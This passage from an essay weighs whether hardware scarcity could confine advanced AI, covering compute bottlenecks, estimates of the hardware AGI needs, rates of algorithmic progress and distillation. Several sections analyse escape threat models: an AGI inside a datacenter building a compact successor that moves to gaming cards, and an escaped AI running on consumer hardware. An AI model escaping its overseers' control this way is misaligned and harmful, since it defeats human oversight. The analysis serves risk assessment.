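- huge amounts of compute that are easy to get
- accurate simulations of the world
- an AGI that works without any human help
- an ASI far beyond human ability

If each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 percent.

The opponent replied that the four conditions are not independent. An AGI that does research without help makes a far-superhuman successor more likely, and that successor would be better at writing simulations. If the first condition has a 50 percent chance, and each of the others has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones are true, the chance of all four is about 26 percent. The opponent also thought that some of the conditions were unnecessary, since very smart human-level AIs could get a long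 way just by thinking faster, and that even 6 percent would be an alarming risk of extinction. The commenter also seemed uneasy about this reasoning, admitting that people who always trust the long record of false alarms will have no defence against a danger that gives no warning.

### Faster AI research on the same chips

AI research has its own version of the prototype, which is a training experiment. An experiment needs chips, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would stop AI from rapidly improving its own software without more hardware. It uses a standard formula from economics, which with equal weights is

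Y = (0.5 × K<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5 × L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the speed of software progress, K is the amount of compute and L is the amount of research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily labour can stand in for compute. At ρ = −1 the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. At any negative ρ there is a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed, and as ρ approaches zero the maximum rises without limit. With compute fixed, progress would be this many times faster than today:

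| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI, arguing that compute would be a serious bottleneck, used −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing. Forethought thinks the right value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Factory studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas the takeoff scenario multiplies labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Unlike a washing-machine factory, AI researchers could adapt to a shortage of chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping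 failures early.

More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought rejects the objection that only experiments close to the size of the biggest models count. It points out that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because the biggest models have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is a good reply, but total compute was growing quickly throughout that period, so we can't tell from it what would happen if that growth stopped.

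Forethought concludes that compute probably won't stop the acceleration early but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note, and the range is a judgement rather than an output of the formula. Someone who accepted the range would think Monroe is more likely right than wrong about hardware as a brake, but would still see a substantial chance that he is wrong.

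The AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, gives compute a larger role. One of its developers used it to see what would happen if compute for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027. With the default settings, an AI able to take over a laboratory's programming arrives in 2030, and an ASI follows 1.33 years later. With compute frozen, that AI arrives in 2039, and an ASI follows well over five years later.

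The result depends heavily on when the freeze begins. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029 instead, the automated programmer arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because the laboratories have already bought most of the chips they need. The step to ASI still takes four years, roughly three times as long as without the freeze.

These results follow from estimates that the developers based partly on interviews and surveys. They assume that ten times more compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times more productive, whereas 100 times more programming labour doubles its productivity. They also assume that programming labour from AIs, however much there is, can multiply research effort by at most 15. The long delay depends on that limit. Even so, a takeoff of four or five years on fixed hardware is much closer to what Monroe expects than one that takes a week.

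There is also some evidence from Moonshot, a Chinese company that may soon lose much of its hardware. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, partly because of the new American rule and partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training models on their models' answers. Moonshot's estimate is a guess about a company that still relies on human researchers, and it concerns losing chips, whereas an AGI in a fast takeoff would keep the ones it had.

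## Whether better algorithms could make the hardware unnecessary

The most serious objection to Monroe's argument is that an AGI that keeps its chips can continue to improve its software, perhaps enough that it no longer needs those chips. Inspecting every datacenter in the world would achieve very little if a gaming computer could run the same AI.

### The case for one gaming card

Steven Byrnes makes this case in detail in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run human-level AGI at human speed. The AGI must be as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. But Byrnes allows about three years for people to improve the algorithms once they know how to build such a system, so the first AGI could be far less efficient.

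Byrnes starts from the brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He estimates that each one passes on a signal every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals per second. At one FLOP per signal, the upper figure is roughly what an RTX 4090 can do. Byrnes expects the true requirement to be lower, because a program can do the neurons' job without imitating each neuron. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly, but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He guesses that this cuts the requirement by a factor of about 100, and admits that he gives no justification for the number.

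For memory, he guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the same sort of knowledge as a language model, and that this would compress to about 10<sup>10</sup> bits. The whole cortex would then hold around 10 GB. An RTX 4090 reads its memory at 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all the AGI's stored knowledge 100 times a second.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit on memory to about 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept the 75 percent figure, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 GB is about four times what an RTX 4090 can hold, so the card would need additional memory at the new limit.

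Ordinary computer memory may be able to hold the weights of a model too large for a single GPU. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes a machine with one RTX 4090 and 468 GiB of ordinary memory that ran a model with 748 billion weights at about 79 tokens per second. The weights take up 510 GB, which would otherwise fill the memory of 22 of those cards. Reading all of them for every token at that speed would take 40 terabytes per second, so the method only suits models that use a small fraction of their weights at each step. Plenty of companies have enough memory to do this, though few people have it at home.

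A commenter under Byrnes's post thought Byrnes had confused the amount of information in a brain with the size of the network that processes it. On this view, a network can be compact or quick to use, but not both. An efficient network with 10<sup>14</sup> connections would have to fetch about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second. An RTX 4090 fetches 10<sup>12</sup>, so the fetching alone would need 100 cards. Storing the connections at one byte each would take over 4,000.

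Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI accelerators, assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, all updating 1,000 times a second. This comes to 6.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, or about 48 datacenter cards after allowing for inefficiency. Storing the connections would also take 68 terabytes of memory, which raises the total to 960 cards. The computation estimate looks much too high, because Byrnes has good reasons to think synapses carry at most about one signal a second. The disagreement about memory is harder to settle.

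Byrnes replied that existing models for language, speech and images use 100 to 100,000 times less than 68 terabytes. The engineer agreed that an AGI would probably need less than a full copy of the brain's connections, but doubted it would fit on an RTX 4090.

Byrnes also mentions a much higher estimate from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, for an AGI five years after its first demonstration. That AGI would have to meet a lower standard than von Neumann's.

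| Estimate | Processing | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second | 10 GB, later 100 GB | One RTX 4090 |
| Commenter on bandwidth | 10<sup>14</sup> bytes fetched per second | Not given | 100 RTX 4090s |
| Accelerator engineer | 6.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second | 68 terabytes | 48 datacenter cards for computation, 960 for memory |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second | Not given | About 300 H100s |

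Even the highest of these is less than a tenth of Monroe's 10,000 H100s, although Monroe's figure is for an ASI.

Some people expect to need even less hardware than Byrnes does. Monroe recalls that Max H had a single card in mind, perhaps an RTX 4070, but in the December 2023 thread Max H's choice is the weaker RTX 2070. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes finds this hard to believe because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

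### Shrinking a brain onto an RTX 2070

The hardware commenter in the December 2023 thread estimated how much optimisation the single-card view requires. They assumed that a machine equivalent to a human brain needs 800 H100s, mainly for their memory. To fit on an RTX 2070, it would have to use 5,300 times less computation and 8,000 times less memory.

Those two numbers shouldn't be used together because they start from different amounts of hardware. The first compares 80 H100s, which can do 316,640 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an RTX 2070, which can do 60 trillion. The second compares 800 H100s, which have 64,000 GB of memory, with the RTX 2070's 8 GB.

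| Starting point | Reduction in computation | Reduction in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 80 H100s | 5,300 times | 800 times |
| 800 H100s | 53,000 times | 8,000 times |

The correction seems to help the commenter, but the 53,000 figure is misleading because if the 800 chips are there for their memory, much of their computing power would be idle. The accelerator engineer's figure for the brain, which is already high, implies a reduction in computation of only about 1,100 times, so memory is the bigger obstacle.

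The commenter thought that known methods might save about a factor of 100. Skipping unimportant weights could give a factor of ten, and lower precision would supply the rest. That estimate is a little high for memory, because the calculation already assumes one byte per weight. Going down to one bit would save at most a factor of eight, for a total of 80. Someone would still have to find another factor of 100.

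Very low precision can also reduce accuracy. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a 27-billion-weight model compressed to a 7.2 GB file, about two bits per weight. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but got 12 of 47 test cases right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. The test is small, and all the losses came from one type of answer.

The commenter doubted that algorithms could improve much more and compared them to steam engines. By the commenter's figures, the first steam engine, Thomas Newcomen's, was 0.5 percent efficient and modern ones reach 91 percent. That is a gain of roughly two orders of magnitude, and no engine can exceed 100 percent.

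The 91 percent is too high. The best steam power stations turn a little under half of their heat into electricity. The ceiling is also below 100 percent, because a heat engine's maximum efficiency is

1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the steam),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600 °C and surroundings at 27 °C, this gives 1 − 300 ÷ 873, or about 66 percent. The total gain since Newcomen is then about ninetyfold, which is still close to two orders of magnitude, and less than a factor of 1.5 remains.

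The history of the steam engine gives the commenter less support. Newcomen built his engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not work out the limit on engine efficiency until 1824. For more than a century, nobody could have calculated whether engines could become twice as efficient or 100 times as efficient.

### Why AGI may have no fixed hardware requirement

The opponent in the thread replied that no known law sets the minimum hardware for AGI in the way that Carnot's limit sets the maximum efficiency of a heat engine. The opponent also argued that AGI is a "vaguely defined level of competence" rather than a fixed computation to be done in fewer steps, so people might reach it by completely different methods that nobody would find by tuning the original one.

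The opponent's example is the board game Go, which a network with 50 million weights plays well. A language model with 400 billion weights, which roughly imitates people who play about as well, is 8,000 times larger. That happens to be the same factor as the memory reduction the commenter thought unlikely. But the small network can only play Go, while an AGI has to handle nearly everything, including tasks nobody trained it for.

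Still, the hardware commenter saw the point and suggested a way to build something like an AGI on an RTX 2070. The computer would store on its drives a separate small model for every known human skill, and load whichever ones the task required. At several gigabytes per second, filling the card's 8 GB takes a few seconds at most. The commenter thought this would work except for tasks that need split-second reactions, such as controlling a robot. But it might take hundreds of terabytes of storage, more than any ordinary home computer has, and the commenter wondered whether compression could reduce that amount.

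This is a substantial concession, since an AI doesn't need quick reflexes to do research or write software. The remaining protection would be the AI's need for storage, which is cheaper than H100s and much harder to track.

The opponent thinks the AGI that runs on an RTX 2070, a consumer GPU, would come from earlier AGIs rather than from humans. Humans would build the first AGI in a hurry, without a good theory of how such systems work, and would probably waste most of the hardware's potential, leaving an overhang. The first AGI, or a large number of them, could think for the equivalent of centuries on the original chips and then design a version for the consumer GPU.

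On this account, the AGI still needs the datacenter at first, so people would have some time to notice what was happening. The scenario depends on how much research the AGI could do there before anyone stopped it. Byrnes adds that even the first AGI may not need a giant datacenter, since far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones, and a startup or university group could find the crucial method first.

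Monroe's claim that finding a more efficient algorithm is NP-complete, even if true, does little to rule this out. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, yet mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points in 2006, and programs find nearly optimal routes through many more. Similarly, an AI looking for better algorithms would only need one good enough to run on the hardware it could get.

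### How quickly algorithms have improved

Monroe asked for evidence that a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency is possible, and some exists. By one widely cited estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But that took 11 years, and researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving now.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that the requirement halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is a little misleading because they don't all measure the same thing. One is for the compute needed for training, and another, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the price of running a model. For a fixed benchmark score, that price has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware leaves about a factor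 of three a year for better algorithms.

Estimates for training are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a fall of about 60-fold a year for abilities that some earlier model already had.

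| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, running a model | 3 times | 8.4 years |
| Epoch AI, training | 10 times | 4 years |
| MIRI, training | 60 times | 2.2 years |

Even the fastest rate is too slow for a takeoff in days. But human researchers achieved these rates, with some help from AI, and an AGI might work faster. The researchers also had a growing supply of compute, which matters a lot.

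In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models with older and newer components and measured how much extra compute the older ones needed to perform equally well. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The main exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, to transformers, the type used in modern language models.

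The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Epoch AI reports that it needed 6.3 times less compute at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A later version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the models of 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, most of which they attribute to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

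The LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the models in question, and small changes in the slope make a big difference over that distance. If the finding is right, though, it supports Monroe. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without growing compute, so an AI confined to the same chips couldn't repeat most of it. The AI might also miss good ideas, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

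Better data may offer a way around this. Ho thinks data accounts for much of the measured progress, and notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. He considers runaway software progress less likely than he did before looking into the subject, but still gives roughly a 15 percent chance of a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year. Forethought puts the chance of a gain that size at 10 to 40 percent.

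### What one card can run in 2026

Small models have improved quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. One model in its data, a version of DeepSeek R1 with 8.2 billion weights, scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The GPT-4 of June 2023 scored 31 percent, though Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion weights, about 220 times as many as the DeepSeek model. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model takes up about 4 GB, so it would fit on an RTX 2070.

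The trend has continued. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B, even without a long chain of reasoning, could match the scores the best reasoning models had reached less than a year before. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the successor to Qwen3.5 27B came within one point of two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the 27-billion-weight model takes up 13.5 GB, so it fits on an RTX 4090 with room to spare.

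Benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of small models, since developers are more likely to tune them for particular tests. Epoch AI warns that the real delay may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. Larger open models are also behind in some of the skills that an escaping AI would use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open models 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

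If a similar delay applied to AGI, a gaming card could run something as capable as the first AGI within a year or two. This would weaken Monroe's hope that hardware will confine advanced AI for decades. It would do less damage to the argument against a sudden takeover, because people would have that time to prepare and the AIs in datacenters would have improved. Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring, because an AI that can design a pandemic is dangerous even if much better AIs exist, and the owners of those better AIs may fail to use them for defence.

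### Running a small model and discovering one

Small models get much of their ability from large ones. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 40 percent fewer weights. Training it took only 3 percent as much compute as training the original, but someone had to train the original first.

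An AGI still in its datacenter could use the chips there to produce a compact successor, which could then move to much weaker machines. Scarce hardware would do little to stop the successor after that. An AI that had already escaped to a few gaming cards would be worse off, because it could run on them but would struggle to train anything better.

Byrnes doubts that this limit is permanent. A person needs about 20 years to grow into a competent engineer, so the brain's "training" takes roughly 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For language models, he cites an estimate that the same ratio could be several hundred million. If researchers made AI learn as efficiently as people do, and one gaming PC could run an AGI, 20 such PCs would have enough computing power to train another AGI in about a year.
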